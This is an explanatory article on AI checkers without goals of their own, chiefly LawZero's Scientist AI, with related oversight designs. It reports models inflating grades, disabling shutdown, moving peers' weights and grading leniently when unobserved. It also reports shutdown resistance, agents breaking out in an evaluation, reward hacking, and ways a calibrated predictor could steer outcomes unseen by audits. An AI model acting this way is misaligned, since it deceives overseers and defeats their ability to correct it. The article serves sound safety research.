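# Oversight AI without goals of its own, and whether it could replace AI agents

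## Why an AI that checks other AIs might have goals of its own

An AI agent chooses actions over several steps to bring about a result. For example, a coding agent given a bug report reads the program, edits files, runs the tests and tries something else if they fail. A checker is an AI system that judges another AI's actions or outputs, such as by grading finished work or stopping a command before it runs. Developers usually build checkers from the same kind of language model as agents, so some researchers worry that a checker could have goals of its own and that these could bias its verdicts. One proposed remedy is a checker that only predicts what an action will cause and has no preference about the outcome. The most developed design of this kind is Scientist AI, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in Montréal in 2025.

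### Why people hand the checking to an AI

The first coding agents relied on the user to check each action and approve it before it ran. This becomes less practical as agents work faster and for longer. The AI company Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models, many of them through its coding agent Claude Code, and found top users letting the agent work alone for more than forty minutes. Experienced users were moving towards automatic approval, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, although they also interrupted more often when something looked odd. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that reviews each action in the user's place. It allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, leaving the agent to look for another way to do the task. In Anthropic's testing,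 the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did.

The volume of communication between agents also makes oversight difficult. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had reached the public internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, put the number of messages and files exchanged among the roughly 1,200 agents at more than 70,000. OpenAI had noticed unauthorised communication in May, but nobody understood its significance until security monitoring prompted a wider investigation on 19 July.

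A checker must also understand what it reads. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the paper that set out the plan for Scientist AI, requires a guarding AI to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, because a cleverer agent could find a way round it. This requirement is sensible, but if developers can only reach that level of capability with the methods they use to make agents, then whatever goes wrong in training the agent can also go wrong in training its checker.

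### How training could produce goals nobody specified

Most current models go through two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a network learns to predict how texts continue, using an enormous quantity of human writing. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the results, and the training software adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this stage to improve reasoning on problems with checkable answers, to teach models to use tools, and to reward behaviour that human raters approve of. In the September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio argues that both stages can leave a model with goals nobody chose.

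Imitation can give a model goals because people write for purposes. A network that predicts the next line of a negotiator's email has to capture, in some form, what the negotiator wants. When someone then uses the network to produce text, the prompt leads it to adopt a persona and write what that kind of person would write. The persona's goals shape the text even if the prompt never mentioned them. Bengio and colleagues add that developers cannot foresee every context in which people will use a model, so they cannot foresee every persona it will adopt. Much human writing is about staying alive and keeping control of one's circumstances, so a model might pick up these goals too.

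Reinforcement learning produces goals more directly, because it selects for behaviour that brings about a scored result. Some goal-seeking is therefore intended, but the model may learn the wrong goal. If raters like agreeable answers, they will reward flattery along with helpfulness, and the model will learn both. This is goal misspecification, in which the score fails to capture what the developer meant. A correct score can also teach the wrong goal. In a toy experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers rewarded a video-game agent for collecting a coin and nothing else. The coin normally lay at the end of the level, so during training nobody could tell whether the agent was seeking the coin or the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

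Some subgoals help with almost any goal. An agent cannot finish its task once someone has switched it off, so a capable goal-seeker has a reason to stay in operation whatever it was built to do. Similar reasoning applies to gathering resources and influence. Researchers call these subgoals instrumental goals, and they can arise without anyone designing them into the agent.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's formal safety argument, calls all of this "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that a system's designers did not specify and may not be able to see in its stated outputs. In this literature, saying that a trained system "wants" something or has a "goal" means that it acts much as it would if it were pursuing the things that earned high scores in training. Bengio says explicitly that the argument does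 not require such a system to have experiences or human-like intentions.

It is easier to show that training could produce such goals than to show that it has. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, found that several sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. The results varied widely between models and with the wording of the instructions. The effect of wording is a reason to interpret these results cautiously. Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the assigned goal, and that the behaviour almost disappeared without such language. On that evidence, much of what looked like a drive to survive may have been an exaggerated response to an instruction.

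### Models that protected other models

An ordinary agent with a hidden goal will tend to reveal it eventually through its actions. A checker does little besides output a grade or a probability, which people or programs then act on. A hidden goal might therefore appear only as a bias in the checker's reports, the same reports people would have relied on to notice that something was wrong.

Yujin Potter and colleagues (2026), at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, ran the experiment most relevant to the worry that an AI checking other AIs might have goals of its own. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that they tested seven models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and three Chinese companies. Each model played a "critic agent" at a fictional firm and either evaluated another model's work or managed the server files holding that model's weights,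 the numbers that make up a trained network. The researchers built the scenarios so that doing the job faithfully would get the other model shut down. They neither told the critic to prevent the shutdown nor stressed the importance of reaching a goal, which sets the study apart from the ones Google DeepMind had criticised.

In one scenario, the critic summarises a year of financial data and assigns a grade from A to C. The data show steady losses, which require a C under the company's guidelines, and a C triggers the shutdown. The critic also learns from company files or a stored memory how its past collaboration with the other model went, including a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of ten.

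All seven models protected their peers at significant rates, by inflating grades, disabling shutdown mechanisms or moving weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer with which it had a good history in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's weights in up to 97%. The models protected trusted collaborators most, but they also protected peers with a bad record. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time with a peer present and 1% of the time without one. In some cases a critic graded accurately when it believed it was being observed and leniently when it did not, which makes it harder to certify a checker by watching it work. Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other models, openly refused the task and argued that the shutdown was unethical. This is one of the better ways for a checker to fail, because an operator can see a refusal.

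The direction of these results looks solid, but their exact size is much less certain. A separate replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, reran the main conditions on five of the models and again found that grades and actions favoured peers, more so when the peers were better liked. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original figures. Its rates for Gemini 3 Flash, the model behind the 99.7%, differed by more than twenty points. When Potter's team reran that model in its own unchanged setup, the results no longer matched its published ones either. The model's developer may have changed it in the meantime.

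Nobody knows why models protect other AIs, as Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn. Possible causes include role-play, patterns learned from training text, an overly broad idea of harm from safety training, and a real tendency towards preservation. Lu and Bengio lean towards imitation of human drives, because breaking rules to save a colleague doesn't serve the user's goal. The replication gives this view some support. When its researchers replaced the AI peer with a human employee facing dismissal, the models protected the human to a similar extent, which looks more like a habit learned from human writing than loyalty among machines. The researchers also tested one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three checkpoints in its later training. The combined rate of misbehaviour hardly changed (16.3%, 17.5%, 15.1%), though its form did. That would fit with the behaviour starting in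 pretraining, but they could not measure the rate in the pretrained version because it could not use tools. The tendency also does not simply grow with capability, since in the Qwen3.5 family it was more common in the smaller models, though unevenly.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the critics are playing a loyal colleague because a file describes a friendship, operators can stop giving them such files. If the tendency comes from something more general in how the models learned, hiding the other party's name will do little, and the training itself has to change. LawZero is working on the assumption that the second explanation is correct.

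### Three components of agency

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which sets out LawZero's proposal, divides agency into three components, each a matter of degree, and calls a system agentic to the extent that it has a lot of all three.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing.

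The third idea is the hardest to grasp, and a simpler example from the same paper helps. A classifier, a program that assigns labels, has no preference among the labels if it is trained to match the frequencies in its data. If the developer counts one label double during training, the classifier does have a preference. Where that label applies 20% of the time, the classifier scores best by answering 33%. This preference is just an asymmetry that did not come from the data, and it involves no wish or plan.

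Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that the dangers they describe require all three components, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, which a checker needs, and restricts the other two, on the principle that safety measures should be redundant. Its only "action" is to return a probability. Its training is meant to give it no preferences, and uses two methods to do this. Contextualisation keeps "someone claimed X" apart from "X is true" in the training data. Consequence-invariance ensures that training never favours a predictor for the effects of its predictions.

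The restriction on affordances is weaker than the restriction on goals, because a checker that decides whether agents may proceed necessarily affects what they do. That influence is large if many agents depend on its answers. The 2025 paper replies that the system has no freedom in choosing its answer, because only one probability is correct given the data. But this holds only at the exact optimum of training, which the paper concedes a real network will only approximate. The system's safety therefore depends mostly on its having no goals.

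### From oracle AI to LawZero

The idea that an AI might be safer if it only answered questions predates today's language models. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways to control an Oracle AI, a system that does not act in the world except by answering questions. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. As with checkers, the danger is that answers change what people do, so an oracle that cared about the result could choose its answers to influence it, perhaps by persuading people to give it more freedom.

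Much of the early work on oracles took the system's motives as given and focused on how to contain it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe their approach as training the AI inside the box, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences. The February 2025 paper proposed building such an AI from two parts, a world model that generates explanations of the data and an inference machine that uses them to give the probability of an answer to a question. The intended uses were protecting people from unsafe agents, helping scientists, and helping to build more advanced AI safely.

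LawZero (2025) announced its founding on 3 June, with Bengio as president and scientific director and a technical team of just over fifteen. In his launch post, *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compared the planned system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. A useful checker must predict what deceptive or ambitious systems will do, so it has to model deception and ambition in great detail. LawZero holds that a machine can have this knowledge without the motives. The overview of agency followed in March 2026 and the formal safety argument that summer.

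### Prior, posterior, calibration and log-odds

That argument is about probabilities. Suppose an agent proposes a command that deletes files, and a checker must estimate the chance that the command destroys data nobody can recover. Past records show that 20 in every 1,000 such commands do. This 2% is the *prior*, the probability before the checker examines this command.

The checker then sees that the command names a folder belonging to a live service. Say that 60% of destructive commands do this, but only 5% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 commands, 12 of the 20 destructive ones will name such a folder, and so will 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The chance that this command is destructive is therefore

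12 / (12 + 49) ≈ 0.197,

or about 20%. This is the *posterior*, the probability after taking the evidence into account. The Scientist AI is supposed to approximate a posterior of this kind for any question one can put in words, conditioned on its entire training dataset.

A checker is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens. For example, about one in five of the commands it assigns 20% should turn out to be destructive. Calibration is necessary but a weak test on its own. A checker that assigned 2% to every command would be perfectly calibrated over these records but useless, because it wouldn't distinguish destructive commands from harmless ones.

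The *log-odds* of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). The prior of 2% has log-odds of −3.89 and the posterior of 20% has −1.41, a rise of 2.48. The folder name is twelve times as common among destructive commands as among harmless ones, so it adds 2.48, the logarithm of 12, to the log-odds whatever the prior. If the prior were 0.01%, the same evidence would raise it to about 0.12%. That rise is tiny in percentage points, but it is as large in log-odds as the rise from 2% to 20%. For rare, severe harms, log-odds are the more useful way to measure a change. They also measure bias. The classifier whose developer counted one label double adds 0.69, the logarithm of 2, to that label's log-odds every time it answers.

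Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call a predictor honest if it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, meaning that the prior, the type of model and the data determine its answers, with no influence from preferences about the answers' effects. An honest predictor can still be wrong. If a checker estimates a 20% chance of harm because the evidence points there, it is honest even if its records were poor. It is dishonest if it reports 2% because a low number lets the command run, even if the command proves harmless. This is hard to detect from outside, because a checker could be well calibrated over thousands of routine commands and skew its answers on the three or four that affect its goal, which would barely change its average record.

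## What it means for a checker to have no goals

A checker can have a good average record and still give a few skewed answers, so LawZero's researchers look instead at how training selects one version of a checker over another. Their requirement, consequence-invariance, is stated in exact mathematical terms, which makes it possible to determine what it rules out and to identify some kinds of steering it would allow.

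### Predicting an agent without being one

Suppose a coding agent has failed the same test five times, and a checker has to estimate the chance that the agent will now delete the test. To estimate this well, the checker has to represent the agent's aim of getting a passing result. It treats that aim only as a fact about the agent, and it outputs a probability, such as 70%. A language model that imitates such agents has the same knowledge but outputs the next command, so the aim shapes what the model does.

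The number a checker gives still affects what people and programs do, so it matters why training produced that number. Suppose a developer has two versions of a checker. The developer could test both on a fixed set of records and keep the more accurate one. Or the developer could put both into service for a month and keep the version whose customers reported fewer incidents. The second method favours anything that lowers the number of reports, including forecasts that reassure customers so much that they stop looking for incidents. Even keeping the version whose live forecasts came true more often would favour a checker that made the world easier to predict.

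In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues allow training only by comparison with fixed records. The rule applies to the Predictor, the trained part of Scientist AI, which takes a question and returns a probability. No part of its training may reward, penalise, rank or select a version of it because of what its deployed answers cause, might cause or ought to cause. This covers the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice among saved copies. The Predictor still learns to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, but training penalises its forecasts only for departing from the evidence.

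The design uses ordinary code around the Predictor to avoid harm. This code reads the Predictor's forecast and applies a rule that people wrote and can inspect.

Observations from after deployment may enter the dataset for a later training run as ordinary records. This means consequences can still shape the checker, but more slowly. A company that retrains every few months and keeps whichever design brings in the most renewals is selecting on consequences, even if every training run obeys the rule.

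### A preference as a broken symmetry

A rule about training code is hard to reason about mathematically, so Bengio and colleagues also define the property as a symmetry. Suppose a city will toss a fair coin next month to decide which of two firms gets a contract, and nothing in the evidence favours either firm. A predictor that gives one of them a 60% chance has a lean that did not come from the evidence, and that lean may affect what happens if people act on the forecast. The symmetry relabels the future so that heads and tails change places, along with everything that follows from them. If a predictor only reports the evidence, its answers stay the same after this swap. A lean towards either firm would make them change.

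Let Ω be the set of all possible worlds, each a complete history with a past and a future, and let P₀ be the prior over them. The past means the training data and anything that could have caused them. A relabelling σ is a one-to-one mapping of Ω onto itself that meets two conditions. Each world ω must have the same past as σ(ω), the world σ sends it to, and every event E must have the same prior probability as its image σE (P₀(σE) = P₀(E)).

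Write Q(y | x) for the probability that a predictor Q gives to y in context x. Write σy for the statement that describes y after relabelling, and σQ for the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the relabelled question. Consequence-invariance means that for every permitted σ:

- the predictor gives the same answers, Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x);
- the training objective J, which measures a predictor's error, gives the same score, J(σQ) = J(Q);
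- the training process ν is as likely to take σQₜ₋₁ to σQₜ in one update as to take Qₜ₋₁ to Qₜ, which in symbols is ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁).

The design requires this symmetry of the objective and the update, but not of the Predictor. A network that starts from random numbers will almost certainly break the symmetry, and a half-trained one makes uneven errors. The definition therefore ensures only that training does not push the Predictor towards a goal. Training could still produce a Predictor with a goal by accident, and LawZero has a separate theorem about how likely that is.

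The Bayesian posterior, which training aims at, does satisfy the condition, and the proof is short. Write D for the training data. The posterior probability of σy given σx is

P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D).

The data belong to the past, and σ leaves the past alone, so σD is the same as D. The fraction is therefore the prior probability of one relabelled event divided by the prior probability of another. Relabelling does not change prior probabilities, so every σ drops out and leaves

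P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D),

which is the posterior probability of y given x. The posterior has only two ingredients, the prior and the data, and σ changes neither of them.

An invariant predictor can still be inaccurate. For example, one that answers 50% to every question is invariant. Invariance rules out a certain kind of bias, but accuracy has to come from another part of the design.

An objective that rewards outcomes, by contrast, is not invariant under every permitted relabelling. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but deploying one makes event A more likely and deploying the other makes event B more likely. Suppose also that a permitted relabelling swaps A and B. An objective that favours A will score the A-promoting predictor better. After the swap, it should favour the other predictor, but invariance means that neither score changes, so the order can't flip, which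 is a contradiction. Bengio and colleagues offer this as an argument about the standard kind of violation. They leave open how the informal rule about training signals relates to the formal definition.

### A random walk that obeys its forecasts

The clearest test of the definition is a toy example in which the need to be accurate barely limits what a predictor can do. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at each tick. Before each step, the predictor publishes its probability that the marker will go right. The marker then goes right with that probability, except that the actual probability always stays between 1/4 and 3/4.

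Any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is therefore correct. If the predictor publishes 30%, for example, the chance is 30%. A predictor could use this freedom to steer the marker. To bring it to 5, the predictor would publish 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of 5, 1/4 whenever it is to the right, and 1/2 when it is at 5. The marker would reach 5 after ten steps on average and would then spend about 78% of its time within one step of it. These forecasts would all be perfectly calibrated, so an audit of the predictor's accuracy would find nothing wrong.

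Consequence-invariance does find something wrong. Consider the relabelling that reflects the future in a mirror. It reverses every random bit that drives the steps and replaces each published forecast q with 1 − q, so a step to the right becomes a step to the left and position z becomes −z. The random bits are as likely to fall one way as the other. If the prior also treats all possible published forecasts as equally likely, the mirror preserves the prior and is a permitted relabelling. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

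Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

Define the push at position z as b(z) = Q(right | z) − 1/2, which is positive when the forecast moves the marker right and negative when it moves the marker left. The equation becomes

b(−z) = −b(z), and so b(0) = 0.

Steering to 5 breaks this rule, which says that b(−3) must be the negative of b(3). Because 5 lies to the right of both 3 and −3, the predictor has to push right at both positions, so b(3) and b(−3) are both positive. The same contradiction arises for any target except 0. The predictor would also have to push towards such a target from position 0, where the rule requires b(0) to be 0.

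A predictor that steers the marker to 0 obeys the rule because its pushes on the two sides are mirror images. It pushes left when the marker is on the right, with b(3) = −1/4, and right when the marker is on the left, with b(−3) = +1/4. An invariant predictor could therefore hold the marker at 0 indefinitely, as firmly as the other predictor held it at 5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this. The definition therefore does not rule out a goal that every symmetry leaves unchanged.

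An invariant predictor could also steer towards a pair of targets. The rule allows it to push the marker outwards to either 5 or −5 and hold it there, as long as it doesn't favour one over the other. If both outcomes were harmful, this restriction would offer little protection.

A second version of the example removes the loophole at 0. The marker moves around a ring of K positions, and a random draw after deployment sets its starting position. Rotating the ring is a permitted relabelling, so an invariant predictor must push the marker equally hard and in the same direction at every position. The predictor can make the marker drift around the ring but can't make it settle anywhere. This version is also more robust, because the relabelling changes only random bits and needs no assumption about the prior over published forecasts.

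### Where the definition gives little protection

The number line example depends on that assumption about the prior. Suppose the prior were certain that the predictor would publish the forecasts that steer to 5. The mirror would no longer preserve the prior, because it would turn an expected pattern into an impossible one. The posterior would predict a walk to 5 and still count as consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior in this way. Invariance therefore means neutrality relative to a prior, and somebody who engineered the prior or the data collection to favour an outcome could get a biased predictor that still satisfies the definition. Bengio and colleagues exclude such tampering from their guarantee.

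The definition also requires symmetries. Bengio and colleagues model the world as a set of equations driven by random bits, and reversing any future bit is a permitted relabelling, so some symmetries always exist. But when the past already determines an outcome, no relabelling can change it, so the condition doesn't restrict predictions about it. The condition still covers the predictor's influence on the world through its own published forecasts, because those forecasts lie in the future.

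The protection is strongest when a harmful outcome has many equally likely alternatives that exclude one another. If the symmetries connect a thousand such outcomes, an invariant predictor has to push equally towards each, so it can't bring about the harmful one more than one time in a thousand. But most of the harms that worry people don't have such alternatives. For example, "the backup survives" and "somebody deletes the backup" are not interchangeable under any sensible prior, and it takes some work to find a relabelling that maps the second to a different outcome with the same probability. The alternatives must also be expressible in the questions the Predictor accepts. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. It seems the most serious limit, because the strength of the guarantee for a particular harm depends on how many such alternatives there are, and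 nobody has counted them.

To show that a predictor breaks the symmetry, a tester has to find a relabelling that moves the relevant events and preserves the prior over the whole world, and then find answers that differ. Bengio and colleagues say that the requirement on training is difficult to test or certify from outside behaviour, and that they may eventually want a weaker one. They would rather build the property into the training objective. For example, the objective could have one part for beliefs that explain the data and another for forecasts of the future, with a block that stops errors in the forecasts from altering the explanations. They say this satisfies the informal rule, but they have not shown that it meets the formal definition.

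The condition on updates requires training to treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart identically. Real networks learn some patterns of words more easily than others, and a relabelled event can take a very long sentence to describe. Exact invariance is therefore unlikely in any system that reads ordinary language, and nobody has worked out how much protection approximate invariance would give.

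### Statelessness, counterfactual oracles and myopic training

Several older ideas also aim to stop a question-answering system from steering the world, and they are easy to confuse with consequence-invariance. The simplest is statelessness, which Scientist AI also requires. A stateless predictor's answer depends only on the current question, and it has no memory that it can write to and read later. Developers can enforce this with ordinary engineering and verify it by inspection, which is an advantage over a symmetry that nobody can test. Statelessness stops a predictor from keeping notes on a plan's progress, but the strategy that steers the marker to 5 needs only the marker's current position. A stateless checker could also follow a long plan if it received the task's history with each question.

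A counterfactual oracle accepts that the system has a goal and arranges matters so that steering does not serve it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed the worst, an extremely intelligent system that seeks reward and would escape if it could. Each time it answers a question there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic process waits for the real outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and pays the reward. If no erasure occurs, the system shuts down with zero reward before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

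R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. An answer can earn reward only when nobody reads it, so the system gains nothing by choosing words that influence a reader. Its best policy is to report what it expects to happen if its answer stays hidden.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was public, investors reacted, and the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 and had a forecast of 6 therefore earned 7.8. The network learned only from cases where its forecast was erased, and its error in those cases fell to zero. The error remained in the public cases because the network was predicting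 what profits would be without its forecasts.

This design works even if the system has goals, provided the scoring process is secure, but it has a serious drawback for a checker. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is only useful if somebody gives the treatment in an erasure. Similarly, scoring a forecast that a command will destroy a database requires an operator to occasionally run the command without seeing the warning, which nobody would accept when the forecast is of a catastrophe. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against putting an erased question to a second oracle, because the first would then take the second's influence into account. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the model that the system uses for planning. This removes the need for real erasures, but the safety of the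 answers then depends on how the system plans.

Myopic training limits how far ahead a system's goal extends. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts the total reward over a whole task, so an early action can earn credit for making a later reward easier to get. Myopic training credits each action only for the reward that immediately follows it. This alone leads to poor planning, so *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) adds an overseer who scores each action in advance for how useful it is likely to be later. The system still learns to plan, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer, who must never base the score on actual outcomes.

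A coding experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash showed the benefit of MONA. The model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct tests so trivial that almost any program would pass. Its measured score rose, but the quality of its programs stayed low when the researchers judged them with separate tests. With MONA, the measured score was lower but the programs were much better. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current ones.

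A MONA agent still has a reason to mislead its overseer, because its current reward includes the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method can't prevent flattery, which takes only a single answer. This is a serious gap for a checker, whose verdict is also a single answer. Consequence-invariance is stricter because it forbids rewarding any effect of an answer, even an immediate one such as the reader's pleasure. Myopic training may also reduce performance, because a system that learns only plans its overseer understands will miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

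### Narrow classifiers and formal verification

A developer might avoid most of this by building a narrow harm classifier, which looks for one kind of problem, such as instructions for making a weapon, and returns a label. It learns from labelled examples and needs no general model of the world, so it has little ability to form or pursue a plan. Testers can also measure its error rates directly. But many harmful actions look ordinary unless one works out what they lead to. Deleting a folder, for example, may be routine, or it may destroy the only backup. A classifier that could tell such cases apart across all the tasks agents perform would no longer be narrow.

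Short answers limit an oracle's influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth" oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe, which in the extreme case is just yes and no. A single yes is very unlikely to talk anyone into anything, but the limit weakens as answers accumulate. If five bits is the longest message that people trust, and they ask two oracles for five bits each, the combined ten-bit message may be dangerous even though both halves are safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist that the oracle receive its reward for each answer, and that the episode end, before the next question, so that the oracle cannot use one answer to set up a later one. A guardrail, a checker that can block actions, may give thousands of yes-or-no verdicts a day, which together form a large channel of influence.

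Formal verification takes the opposite approach to narrowness. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model or a bound on the probability that it does. Bengio co-wrote the paper, which lists his earlier proposals as members of the family.

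This approach requires no information about an agent's motives. If the proof is sound and the model is right, a scheming agent is as safe as an honest one, even in situations that no tester thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this with testing, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users bypassed its safety measures within a day.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model, which has to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Someone also has to define harm precisely enough to prove things about it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes suitable world models as "challenging to construct". In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback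 can spread into unsafe decisions and survive later updates. Scientist AI can be seen as an attempt to keep the world model but relax the requirement for proof. It accepts questions in ordinary language, including vague ones about harm, and returns a probability instead of a verifier's certificate.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, set out to build the verified version. Its *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025) described a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's central idea was a "gatekeeper", a checker in the full sense, which would use a formal world model and safety specifications to catch the risks of other AI agents. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed for the next phase of that work, ARIA changed course. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it moved effort from the gatekeeper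 to mathematical tools and turned its applied work towards cybersecurity. ARIA (2025) attributed the decision to frontier AI progressing faster than the programme's designers had expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* now describes a toolkit with which fleets of AI agents can produce formally verified artifacts, such as software that comes with a proof of its correctness.

ARIA did not report that the gatekeeper had failed, so the change is weak evidence against the idea. It does suggest that verification is most practical at present where engineers can write down what correct behaviour is. They often can in the new plan's applications, which include software verification, hardware security and the control of physical systems. An agent that sends emails and negotiates with suppliers has no such specification, and a general predictor would be most useful for agents like this.

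### Whether a measure of goals could catch a failure

Consequence-invariance constrains how a checker is trained, and we can infer little from it about the finished checker. It would help to have a way to test whether a finished checker has goals. The best-developed candidate is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues proposed in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

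To compute MEG, a researcher proposes a goal, works out how something pursuing that goal would behave at each level of competence, and picks the level that best predicts the observed behaviour. The score is the average log-probability of the behaviour under that prediction minus its average log-probability under random guessing. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse is after the cheese has an average log-probability of −0.50, and random guessing has −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score zero.

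MEG could catch the predictor that steered the marker to 5. If the predictor could publish only 1/4 or 3/4, every forecast it made while the marker was away from 5 would fit the goal of staying near 5 perfectly and contribute the full 0.69. A theorem in the same paper shows that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. A tester therefore need not follow a longer scheme to its end.

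But somebody has to think of testing for 5, or at least for the marker's position. MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to unknown goals by searching over many possible ones, but the researcher still chooses which features of the world those goals can involve. If the system cares about a feature that the researcher left out, its score can be misleadingly low. If the researcher includes the system's own outputs, almost any consistent behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal, and MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very insightful. Computing MEG also requires running different policies in the environment, so a log of past verdicts isn't enough. The search may be intractable in large settings, and their own experiments used a grid of forty squares.

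MEG has two further problems that are specific to checkers. It measures behaviour only in the situations a tester samples, so it can miss a few skewed answers as easily as average accuracy can. An honest checker may also score above zero. When it forecasts a high chance of harm, a guardrail blocks the command, so its answers fit the hypothesis that it is trying to prevent harm, even if it only reports the evidence. A tester would have to separate the goal that people wrote into the surrounding code from any goal in the predictor.

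Other measures take somewhat different approaches. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) measures how much more likely a system's behaviour would be if one sampled policies that pursue rewards than if the sampling were less goal-directed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal that the user has given it. If random play scores 20 on a task, full use of the model's abilities would score 90 and the model actually scores 70, its goal-directedness is (70 − 20)/(90 − 20), or about 0.71. This method does not test for hidden goals, but it could offer a clue, since a checker that predicts harm well in isolated questions and badly when its answer decides whether an agent may proceed is not using its full ability in the second case. Such a shortfall would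 not have to come from a hidden goal, however. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested fell short of full effort on simple block-stacking tasks, often because they took too few measurements.

Even with better statistics, there are theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour alone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on such predictions, assuming that the agent uses a model of the world to guide its actions.

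Looking inside the network may work better. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B cross a grid to a goal square, and trained small programs called probes to read information from its internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the positions of the model and the goal, along with parts of the model's plan. In the behavioural tests, the researchers also put a useless key on the grid. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. Nobody had asked for the key, so this is a small example of behaviour that departs from the stated goal in a consistent direction. The researchers could detect it because they had placed the key themselves and knew the best route on every grid.

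Testers could look for a hidden goal by building situations in which many different forecasts would be equally accurate, because the forecast helps decide the outcome, and then checking whether the checker's forecasts consistently lean one way. There would be no reason for honest errors to favour one outcome across many such situations. Tests like this can expose a goal, but they can't prove that a checker has none, because a checker that recognised the test could hide its lean, and one whose goal concerned something absent from the tests would show no lean.

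## Training a system to explain human text instead of imitating it

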